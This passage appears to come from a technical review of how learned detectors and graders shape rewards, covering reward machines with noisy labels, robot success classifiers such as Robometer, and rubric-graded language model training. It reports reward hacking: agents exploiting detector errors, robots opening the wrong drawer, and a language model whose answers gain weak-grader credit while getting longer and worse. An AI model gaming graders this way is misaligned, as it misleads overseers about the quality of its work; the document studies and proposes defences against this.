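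IBU therefore works when each reading is about a new event, such as another crossing, and fails when many readings are about one lasting fact, such as the state of the dishes. Naive works when the more likely answer happens to err on the safe side. Testing the detector's accuracy doesn't show whether either method will work, because that depends on how the task uses the labels.

In Colour Matching, optimization moved the agents towards states where the detectors were reliable. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar starts to count as touched, and Li and colleagues think the trained cars avoided this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillars. On 100 recorded runs of a random policy, only TDM tracked the machine's state accurately, so a team relying on that test would have underestimated how well the other two methods work in practice.

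Colour Matching is also the only environment where the agents had to rely on learned detectors that stayed fixed while their own behaviour changed. In Traffic Light and Kitchen the detectors kept learning, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that hidden information causes trouble even without a shift in the states the agent visits. The failures in those two environments come from what the camera could not capture and from how the agent combined its readings, so they are not evidence that agents drift out of the region where a detector was validated. Such drift was possible only in Colour Matching, where any that occurred did no visible harm.

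### How the agents failed despite true rewards

The Kitchen failure earns less true reward than cleaning does. A robot that goes in and cleans loses 0.05 for the door and 0.05 for each chore, with two chores on average, so it earns about 0.85 before discounting. A robot that leaves the house without looking earns 1/27 on average, or about 0.04. Wandering in the foyer earns nothing.

Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is optimal in their setting, because rewards depend on what actually happens and the policy may use everything the agent has observed. An agent that stays in the foyer has therefore failed to learn the best policy for its reward. By contrast, if a robot exploited a detector-based reward, its unwanted behaviour could be the best policy for the reward it received.

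The tracked state probably interferes with learning by mixing up situations that deserve different values. Learning algorithms estimate how much reward usually follows each situation, and here the agent partly relies on the tracked state to tell situations apart. In Gold Mining, reward often follows the state "has gold" because in some runs the robot really has gold. Digging at the pyrite cell puts the robot into the same tracked state, so the algorithm may assign that dig some of the value it learned from real gold. The robot had a record of which cells it had dug, and could in principle have learned that the pyrite cell never yields reward. But its value estimates were simple sums of separate terms, so they blended what it learned from gold with what it learned from pyrite.

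A similar explanation fits Traffic Light. If the agent drives forwards through a red light, the detector registers the colour, the tracked state changes, and the agent's estimate of its future reward can fall at once. If the agent reverses through a red light, the tracked state still records no violation, so there is no reason for the estimate to fall. The penalty arrives later, at home, where it appears random. The agent's memory could in principle connect the two events, but Li and colleagues trained that memory on stretches of only four steps at a time, which would make a longer connection hard to learn.

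In Kitchen, IBU's belief is close to 1 before the robot does anything. Opening the door and washing the dishes bring immediate penalties but barely change the tracked state, so the agent gets little sign that the work has brought it closer to the reward. Li and colleagues say that the belief leaves the agent with no incentive to enter. This is true of the incentive the agent estimates, but the actual reward for cleaning was available throughout.

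Paying the agents according to their tracked states would make these behaviours more attractive:

- In Gold Mining, a trip to the depot with pyrite would earn the full reward of 1, and the pyrite cell is close by.
- In Traffic Light, a Naive agent that reversed through the junction would pay no penalty for red lights at all.
- In Kitchen, leaving after ten steps in the foyer would earn about 0.95 under IBU, which is more than the 0.85 for doing the work.

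The two kinds of failure should respond differently to further training. More practice or a better memory might correct the behaviour of an agent that has misjudged a true reward, because each mistake reduces the reward it receives. If the reward comes from the mistaken labels, further training would only make the agent better at producing them. The experiments with true rewards therefore can't establish how common exploitation would be, but they show that a faulty tracker can produce bad behaviour even when the reward is correct.

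*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, varied the size of the detector's errors in the mining task. One set of errors was spread fairly evenly over the cells, and the other wrongly gave a single worthless cell some chance of containing gold. Naive, called "Thresholding" in that paper, did well while the errors were small. It failed as soon as the belief about any cell crossed 50% and changed that cell's label. A small drop in a detector's accuracy can therefore have no effect or ruin the policy, depending on whether it changes a label.

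IBU did poorly overall in that experiment. A version that treated all digs in one cell as giving the same result was much more robust to the same errors. In the two image-based tasks, the detectors were trained alongside the policy. Thresholding still failed completely in Traffic Light, and IBU failed completely in Kitchen.

The 2022 paper reports that IBU agents usually "exploited errors" in the labels by digging again in the same square, but these extra digs earned no reward. They only changed the agent's estimate, so that its situation looked like ones that had led to a reward in other runs.

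TDM avoids these problems, but its network predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so it lacks the convenience of detectors that can be used for many tasks. Training it also requires the true machine states. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may occur too rarely in the training data for the network to learn them, and that deploying TDM could then lead to poor outcomes. In the delivery example, the loss of a parcel in the street might be such a transition.

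### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

In all these experiments the agents knew the reward machine in advance. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) proposed Prob-IRM, a method for agents that must also learn the machine. Parać and colleagues extended the method in 2026 to neural-network policies and to an environment with continuous movement.

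Each run gives a probability for every event at every step. In the 2026 version, Prob-IRM draws ten definite traces from these probabilities and labels each with the run's actual outcome (success, dead end or neither). A logic-based search then looks for a short machine that classifies the traces correctly. Each misclassified trace adds a penalty to the machine's score, with larger penalties for traces that came up more often. A machine that ignores a rare sensor error therefore receives only a small penalty. The method searches for a new machine when the current one becomes too inaccurate at predicting how runs end.

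The policy's reward in the 2026 work does depend on the detectors. Parac and colleagues track the machine's state with IBU. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a dead end, the basic reward at each step is

(rise in belief in success) − (rise in belief in failure)

Over an episode, this reward adds up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, apart from any belief in either at the start. An agent that ends 60% confident of success and sure that it hasn't failed earns 0.6, whether or not the coffee reached the office. Parac and colleagues also add smaller rewards for apparent progress, in a form intended not to change which policy is best. The overall scheme is much closer to a detector-based reward than anything in Li and colleagues' experiments, and it uses the tracking method that led the mining robot to dig in one place.

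Parac and colleagues recognize the danger. In their example, an agent on a coffee square keeps pushing against a wall. The sensor fires each time, and the belief that the agent has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has not moved. They nevertheless report "minimal practical impact" in their experiments.

The type of noise may explain why. In the 2024 paper and in the main experiments of 2026, each sensor's sensitivity and specificity are fixed, so its errors are random and don't depend on what the agent does. If the sensor makes a fresh random error each time, three firings in a row are good evidence. For the coffee sensor, the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule becomes

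(0.99³ × 2/108) / (0.99³ × 2/108 + 0.01³ × 106/108) ≈ 0.9999

so a belief of 0.96 would be too cautious. Three false firings in a row on an empty square would happen only once in a million attempts, and no square would be reliably wrong. If the sensor instead makes the same mistake on every visit to a square, the second and third firings add nothing, and the agent can return to that square whenever it wants a higher belief.

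Accumulated belief affected one experiment, in which Parac and colleagues made three of the office grid's sensors noisy at once. The machine Prob-IRM learned outperformed the correct handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine could go directly from the start to success if coffee and the office appeared together, and false readings moved a little belief along that path at every step. Episodes end once the belief in a final state reaches one half, so some could end before the agent had done the task. The learned machine accumulated this belief more slowly.

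They also ran one test in which the errors depend on where the agent goes, replacing the random sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These classifiers always give the same answer for the same observation, so their mistakes recur. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must avoid. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than an agent with the handcrafted machine, and both fell short of the best performance. The classifiers also made errors about more events than the sensors in the main experiments did, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of recurring mistakes.

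With random errors, Prob-IRM usually performed as well as the handcrafted reward machine, though it took longer to learn. The main experiments added noise only to the sensors for the first required events and tested those sensors at confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. An older method that trusts every label did well on most tasks without noise but much worse once noise was added. At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM could handle sequences of up to three locations, but its performance began to decline at four and fell sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that clean examples of a completed task become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

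They also tested using a cut-off to turn the probabilities into definite labels. With all the sensors at 80% confidence, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned no machine. A designer using a cut-off therefore has to know roughly how reliable the sensors are.

Learning the reward machine from examples brings a different risk, unrelated to sensor errors. Suppose the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful run then includes coffee, so the shortest reward machine that fits the data requires only a visit to the office. Parac and colleagues point out that this reward machine accepts runs the environment can't produce. It works because of an unwritten assumption about the environment, which will become false if someone opens a second door to the office.

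Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent learns for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, perhaps from a human supervisor. The delivery company would have to find out after each run whether the customer had received the parcel. If it relied on the "delivered" detector instead, Prob-IRM could learn a machine that treats the shadow at the garden gate as a successful delivery.

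### Other ways of handling uncertain labels

Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) trained agents to follow temporal-logic instructions using an uncertain event detector, with one policy for acting and another for querying. Li and colleagues describe this method as a form of IBU that updates its belief only at certain intervals. Updating less often would slow the false growth of belief in a case like the kitchen, but the method would still treat each update as independent evidence. An agent that learns when to query also has some control over which readings it receives, even if the detector's errors are random.

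Umili and colleagues (2023) applied reward machines to tasks with visual input, an approach they call visual reward machines. Li and colleagues also compare this method to IBU. A network that recognizes events in images tends to repeat its mistakes on similar images, so the errors an agent encounters depend on where it goes and looks.

Another approach is to improve the detector during training. According to Parac and colleagues, Verginis and colleagues (2024) turn uncertain labels into definite ones while learning a better estimate of the true labelling function. If the estimate changes too much, they restart learning the reward machine. This could correct a mistake that recurs in one place, if later observations there are informative. But the method requires recognizing when the agent has returned to the same state, which is difficult for a robot that never sees exactly the same view twice.

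## Experiments with robots trained against learned success detectors

A person can also correct a detector while the robot is training. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, did this for robot arms whose reward comes from a goal classifier, a neural network that estimates from a camera image how likely it is that the task is complete. They note that, as in the shadow run, a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier may wrongly label as successes. In their view, preventing this would require failure examples covering the entire state space, which nobody can collect in advance.

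### Asking a person about the likeliest successes

At fixed intervals during training, the method selects one state that the robot has visited since the last selection. A person looks at the image of that state and says whether the task is complete, and the method adds the answer to the classifier's training data.

Singh and colleagues got better results by asking about the state with the highest estimated probability of success. The common method of asking about the state the classifier is least certain of did not work well. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring states, so the errors it exploits are false positives, which occur only among states the classifier scores as successes. This matches the one-sided transfer condition, under which a detector such as "delivered" must never fire falsely. The approach would be less useful for "contact", which must never miss a contact. The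 harmful errors would then be among the low-scoring states, which make up nearly all of a typical run, so a person asked to label them would mostly see images in which nothing is touching the robot.

They also adapted a method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, which trains the classifier to distinguish success images from the states the policy visits. The method counts every visited state as a failure, so a state that fools the classifier starts to lose its reward once the policy visits it often. However, this mislabels visited states that are real successes. The method also normally needs a large set of success images, and the person's positive answers add to that set.

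The researchers tested the methods on a real robot arm, starting with 80 success images per task. Training took between one and a half and four hours, with 25 to 75 questions per run, or fewer than one for every 200 steps. The success rates come from 10 trials each:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Visited states count as failures | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
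| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The robot may not have exploited the classifier in every case where the first column shows a zero, because a policy can also fail by learning nothing. In simulated versions of two other tasks, a reward based on the true outcome also failed in most runs because it gave the robot little guidance. But the last column shows that the arm could learn all three tasks when the classifier was updated as the arm's behaviour changed.

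The cloth task also produced a definition gap. For comparison, Singh and colleagues rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper close to a target position. The arm moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped. The position measurement was accurate, but the gripper could reach the target without draping the cloth.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A classifier like this must be rebuilt for every task. General-purpose reward models are meant to avoid that work by judging any video against any written instruction. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on more than a million recorded runs from 21 kinds of robot. It estimates how far a task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. Because a robot might do the wrong task well, they also trained the model to report no progress on videos paired with another task's instruction.

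Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a task in which a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer, an obvious look-alike, is already partly open. If the arm doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, they count a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. Each training run with Robometer gave it 5,040 episodes of practice, and the only reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the episode. Other runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. In both cases the researchers counted outcomes from the simulator's state, so Robometer's errors could not affect the counts.

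Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6. Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs and in three further runs. The Robometer and true-signal runs differed only in their reward, so the reward explains the extra wrong-object failures. RoboReward-8B, a reward model from another group, had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

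The researchers then tried the policies on a physical arm in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet, without any further training. They ran 120 trials for each row of the table:

| Training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
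| True signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the policies trained on the true signal, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in their success rates was too small to measure reliably with this many trials, so a team that tracked only success would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

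### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Robometer had also looked accurate before training began. On 512 runs of the starting policy, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was .850. AUROC is the ranking measure used earlier for the delivery company's image model. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores give .5.

The 512 runs contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Most of the other failures made little progress, and Robometer separated them from the successes with an AUROC of .914. For the wrong-object failures the figure was only .539. Weighting the two by their numbers of failures gives the overall figure:

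(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850

The wrong-object failures have only 17% of the weight in the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that figure would still have been .76.

The average scores are more useful for predicting the effect of training. Successes averaged .64, wrong-object failures .61, and all runs together .32. Weak optimization tends to make a class of runs more common if it scores higher than the other runs, so both successes and wrong-object failures should become more common, as they did.

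To find out what the scores depend on, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of run scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", runs that opened the top drawer averaged .60, and those that opened the middle one averaged .75. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the kind of task, but not usefully on which drawer the instruction named. Two random instructions usually differ in more than the object, which may be why the mismatched pairs in Robometer's training did not prevent this. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

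This differs from the problem Singh and colleagues described. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its runs, so these states were not new to the test. The cause is closer to a definition gap, because the model gave high scores for opening a drawer when the designers meant a particular one.

Stronger optimization can make the damage much easier to see. In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a choice among 24 noise sequences that steer it. In one run with Robometer, success fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 episodes, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings tested this way, which covered both tasks and two reward models. The researchers chose tasks with a tempting wrong object, so these results do not estimate how common the problem is in practice.

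### Predicting which errors will grow

For their second task, Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions before training. A simulated arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so each decoy stack took the place of a correct one. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if a nearly red decoy stood in the second position, but not if the two cubes changed places. They also predicted no increase in a third setting, with the target first and both nearly red and blue decoys in training, because Robometer was better at distinguishing the blue decoy from the target.

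All three predictions held. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first setting and fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two. When the cubes changed places, Robometer's positional bias favoured the correct cube, and the policy reached a high success rate. A good training result is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognizes what the designers care about.

The same reasoning gives a check that a team can carry out before training:

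1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each run a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each run with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

This takes between 120 and 512 runs, few enough for a person to label from video. The check was correct in all nine of the main training studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. Across the drawer experiments with the 24 noise sequences, the gap between the wrong-object average and the overall average correlated at .80 with the measured change in wrong-object failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only .10 with that change.

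The check depends on knowing which runs compete with each other. With the target in the second position, decoy stacks averaged .52, compared with .34 for all runs. A team that made this comparison would have rejected the reward, even though training removed every wrong-object stack. Luo and colleagues had to know how the starting policy picked its cube to choose the right comparison.

As with the neighbours' doors, someone has to anticipate the class of failure, and the starting policy has to produce examples of it. The underlying calculation also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For one reward on the drawer task, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but the measured rise was 16.

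### Removing the unearned score

Luo and colleagues' repair changes the images that Robometer receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. After each simulated run, they go back to the moment of each of the eight video frames, move every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the frame again. If the arm pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm's movements with the drawer still in its original place. The average score for wrong-object failures drops from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27.

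Training on these scores gave almost the same results as training on the true signal. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. In the stacking setting where Robometer had caused the most harm, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the benefit came from moving them back.

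The simple veto on moving unnamed objects did not work as a substitute. On the drawer task, the starting policy moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with the veto reduced the number of successes to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states and an instruction that, unlike "Tidy the table", makes clear which objects should move. The repaired reward also doesn't account for side effects. An arm that drags the upper drawer out while opening the middle one gets the same score as an arm that opens only the middle one. The share of runs that pulled the upper drawer open rose by 4.7 percentage points under the repaired reward and by 5.0 under the true signal, so the repair made this no worse than the true signal did, but neither reward discourages it. Designers who want the other drawers left alone have to add a separate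 clause for that, with its own detector.

Another remedy is a detector trained on the right distinction. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier, which they call a verifier, on 384 runs that the simulator had labelled. Many of these came from policies already optimized against learned rewards, so they included the failures that such training encourages. The researchers tried the verifier alone and multiplied by Robometer's score, on a second cabinet layout with a different starting policy:

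| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Verifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |

The product of the two detectors' scores is a graded version of "and", because a run needs a high score from both. Using the product prevented the increase in wrong-object failures, but the verifier did equally well without Robometer. The protection came from having one detector that could tell the drawers apart.

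These experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the robot trials cover only the drawers. In the main drawer experiment, policies trained on the true signal still failed in 69% of their simulated runs. Wrong-object failures became more common mainly by replacing low-scoring failures. A more capable policy would have fewer low-scoring failures to replace, so it might respond differently.

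### Which sensors reveal a false success

Outside a simulator, a team has to detect wrong outcomes with the robot's own sensors. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared two kinds of sensor on runs that a robot had reported as successes. The robot's check used only joint data, as many real checks do. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot handing over a cube and inserting a peg into a socket, and varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts really failed. Of the 500 reported successes on each task, 48% were false for the cube and 32% for the peg.

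Bedi then trained one classifier on the speeds of the arms' joints and another on the position and size of the object in the final camera image. On 150 test runs per task, they caught these shares of the false successes:

| Task | Joint speeds | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

According to Bedi, the failed handovers changed the weight the arm carried, which affected how the joints moved. A badly seated peg affected their movement much less. The joint classifier also wrongly rejected 19% of the real insertions, compared with 1% for the camera. If a team filtered the reported peg successes with the joint classifier, 17% of those that remained would still be false, compared with about 3% if it used the camera.

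Bedi warns that the joint figures are too optimistic. The simulator had no sensor noise, and the average speeds of real and false successes differed by as little as one part in a thousand, a difference that real sensor noise would hide. In the peg task, the arms also followed a script that used the peg's true position. They adjusted to each displaced peg, so their movements contained information about the outcome that another controller's movements might not. The camera figures also come from clean simulated images, in which the object is easy to find by its colour.

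The study supports pairing a joint-based check with a camera rather than with a second joint-based check, because two checks that read the same joints miss the same failures. But no policy had trained against either classifier. The figures cover only the mistakes of a fixed script, and a policy rewarded for satisfying the camera check might learn to make mistakes that the camera misses.

### When a detector ends one stage of a sequence

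These experiments mostly use one detector to judge one outcome. The product of Robometer and the verifier combines two, but both judge the same event at the end of a run. In a temporal formula, one detector's verdict can decide when the next stage begins. Suppose the arm has to open the middle drawer and then put a cup in it:

F(opened ∧ F stored)

Robometer's published training method uses a detector to end an episode. Luo and colleagues describe a method in which the robot receives a penalty at every step, reduced by its predicted progress, until the success probability exceeds .6 and the episode ends. On 4,464 recorded drawer runs, the probability passed this threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. It also passed sooner for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for the correct drawer, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalties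 earlier. Training on this reward raised success by 5.7 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. The early ending affected only the calculated reward, because the simulated arm always continued to step 300.

The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of runs and the wrong one in 14.1%. If the same test supplied the label "opened" and fired at the rates above, right-drawer and wrong-drawer passes would each make up about 12.6% of all runs, so roughly half of the runs entering the second stage would have the wrong drawer open.

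The result then depends on the second detector. If "stored" fires only for a cup in the middle drawer, opening the wrong drawer earns no reward and training favours the right one. If the second detector can't distinguish the drawers either, a cup in the upper drawer satisfies the formula, and false passes remain about half of the total. If it accepts wrong-drawer runs a tenth as often as correct ones, wrong-drawer runs make up one pass in eleven. The second detector gives this protection only if the designers withhold the reward until the end. A reward machine that also rewards the first stage would reward opening the wrong drawer whatever happened afterwards, though many designers reward each stage because it makes long tasks easier to learn.

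A false completion from the first detector can also take a second, working detector outside the region where it was validated. The second stage now begins with the upper drawer open and the middle one closed, and perhaps nobody has tested the policy or the detector for that stage on such a scene.

Some recent systems use learned detectors to move from one stage to the next. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, compared a visual verifier's outputs with the simulator's state over 23,145 calls. The verifier's detections of completed subgoals were correct 88.6% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each stage, all five detections in a five-stage task would be correct only about 55% of the time. The verifier detected only 61.8% of real completions. After a miss, the controlling program keeps ordering a step that the robot has already finished, which uses up the time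 allowed. Designers who raise the detection threshold to avoid false completions may therefore get more unfinished tasks.

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot in which a vision-language model judges each subtask complete, incomplete or failed. After a verdict of "complete", the robot always goes on to plan its next subtask. If that verdict was false, the planner may notice the mistake because it looks at new camera images first, but its memory also includes the false verdict. The system retrains on its own recordings after another model has checked them. In one simulated benchmark, this raised success from 7.5% to 27.5% over three rounds, and success then levelled off. False completions may also have become more common, since the drawer experiments show that a rise in success doesn't rule this out.

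General-purpose vision-language models often signal success too early, according to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), which tries to correct this by using a few demonstrations to adjust the wording of the instruction before training. In a task with several stages, an early signal would start the next stage before the object was in place. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) uses no learned detectors and moves to the next subgoal when the simulator's state meets an exact condition. This shows how far a policy gets before it fails, but a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have access to such exact state information.

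A direct test would train a policy on a temporal formula over several learned detectors, then use the simulator's state to count the false passes. None of these studies does that, and the nearest controlled comparison covers only a single transition between skills. *Recovery Chaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robot arms to recover from a failure partway through a task by reaching a state where one of the robot's existing skills could take over. One version took its reward from classifiers, trained on a few hundred recorded runs and then frozen, that predicted whether a skill would work from the current state. The other version ran the remaining skills in simulation and gave a reward only if the whole task succeeded.

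| Task | No recovery | Frozen classifiers | Running the remaining skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bread between bins | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Placing a box on a shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% |
| Placing a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% |

Vats and colleagues say the results were weaker because the classifiers, trained only on data from ordinary runs, were too pessimistic, and because the policies settled early on mediocre solutions. They do not blame exploitation. In the shelf task, the better version learned to straighten a slipped box by starting the placing skill from deep inside the shelf, which pushed the box against the back wall. The ordinary runs never included such states. A frozen detector can therefore do harm by rejecting good states as well as by accepting bad ones. The reward may not explain the whole gap, though, because only the better version could hand over to a skill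 as one of its actions.

They also tried a version that brings classifiers back so that it can run the remaining skills less often. It keeps retraining the classifiers on the policy's own runs and uses a classifier only if at least 95% of its positive predictions are correct. When a classifier is confident, the system still runs the remaining skills in a random 20% of cases. On the shelf task, this version ended with a recovery rate similar to that of always running the remaining skills. The random runs keep supplying true outcomes from the states the current policy reaches, including states where a confident classifier is wrong.

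## Experiments with language models judged by separate criteria

Developers also train language models on rewards with two layers. In the first, a detector, usually a second language model called a grader, checks an answer against each criterion on a list, such as "cites a source" or "refuses politely". In the second, a fixed rule combines the results into one reward. Developers can read and test each criterion separately, as they can with a robot's detectors.

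### From propositions to a reward

Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, built a reward of this kind for responses to unsafe requests. A grader answers yes or no to each of a set of propositions, such as that the response contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request. The reward uses the probability the grader gives to "yes". Rules then rank the response as ideal, less good or unacceptable. The choice of grader strongly affected the results.

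More recent work gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, called a rubric. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The grader can read the whole list and give one overall score, or it can judge each criterion separately and let a formula add up the results. The second method is the most common. If hₖ is 1 when the grader accepts criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

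Σ wₖ·hₖ / Σ wₖ

Most of these rules have no temporal operators. They apply to one finished answer, so there is a single set of labels instead of a trace. A weighted sum also has no passing threshold, so the nearest equivalent to satisfying a formula is a higher score.

An answer can score higher and still be worse for two reasons. The grader may credit criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet more criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. Only the second is a clear seam failure. A grader error can also be a seam failure if training has produced answers unlike those the developers tested the grader on, as in the shadow run, but this is harder to establish.

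### When the grader is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments to separate the two causes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. For evaluation only, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same criteria. Any gap between the training score and the panel's score therefore came from the graders, not the rubric.

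GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria on the untrained model's answers, according to the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in each subject. During training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

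The graders often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. They also credited claims missing from the answer, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and both it and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded answers to separate test questions. On difficult medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak. GPT-4o-mini almost never rejected a criterion that Claude accepted, so nearly all its errors were false firings, which are the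 harmful kind when meeting a criterion earns reward.

Their remedy leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that a trick for satisfying one criterion doesn't earn reward every time. Leaving out about half raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than leaving out none. Both graders used the same rubric, so this experiment doesn't test whether the rubric omits something important.

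### When correct verdicts favour worse answers

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model they had trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The same three models made both sets of judgments, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

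The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had nearly tripled in length.

The balance of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. For a given prompt, answers that met more criteria of the first kind tended to be longer and contain more incorrect claims, though not a higher proportion of them. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, where 22.5% of the weight concerns avoiding errors and unwanted content. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. These are correlations,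 and the researchers did not test the effect of changing a rubric's balance.

Some features of the experiment give reason for caution about the reversal. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, so it applied a particular view of quality, though a reasonable one for medical advice. The judges were also language models, and each combination of subject and grader had only one training run.

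The trained model's answers also met only about 43% of the criteria by weight, up from 29%. The experiment shows that a score can rise under accurate grading while quality falls, but not that an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor. A more direct test seems feasible, because even the untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria by weight when the prompt included the rubric. Judging those answers without the rubric would show whether answers that meet most of the criteria are also good.

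Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training, without consulting a panel, by measuring how likely the model would be to write its rubric-guided answers if it could not see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's rubric score, and with the weaker grader both stopped improving at around the same time. With the stronger grader, however, the measure kept improving almost to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric. The measure can therefore be used to detect grader errors but not gaps in the rubric.

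Of the rubric-training studies discussed here, only this one tests for the two causes separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly separates them by using one grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for two sets of criteria. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed criteria like those in its training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physicians' criteria about whether an answer was appropriate for the patient, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

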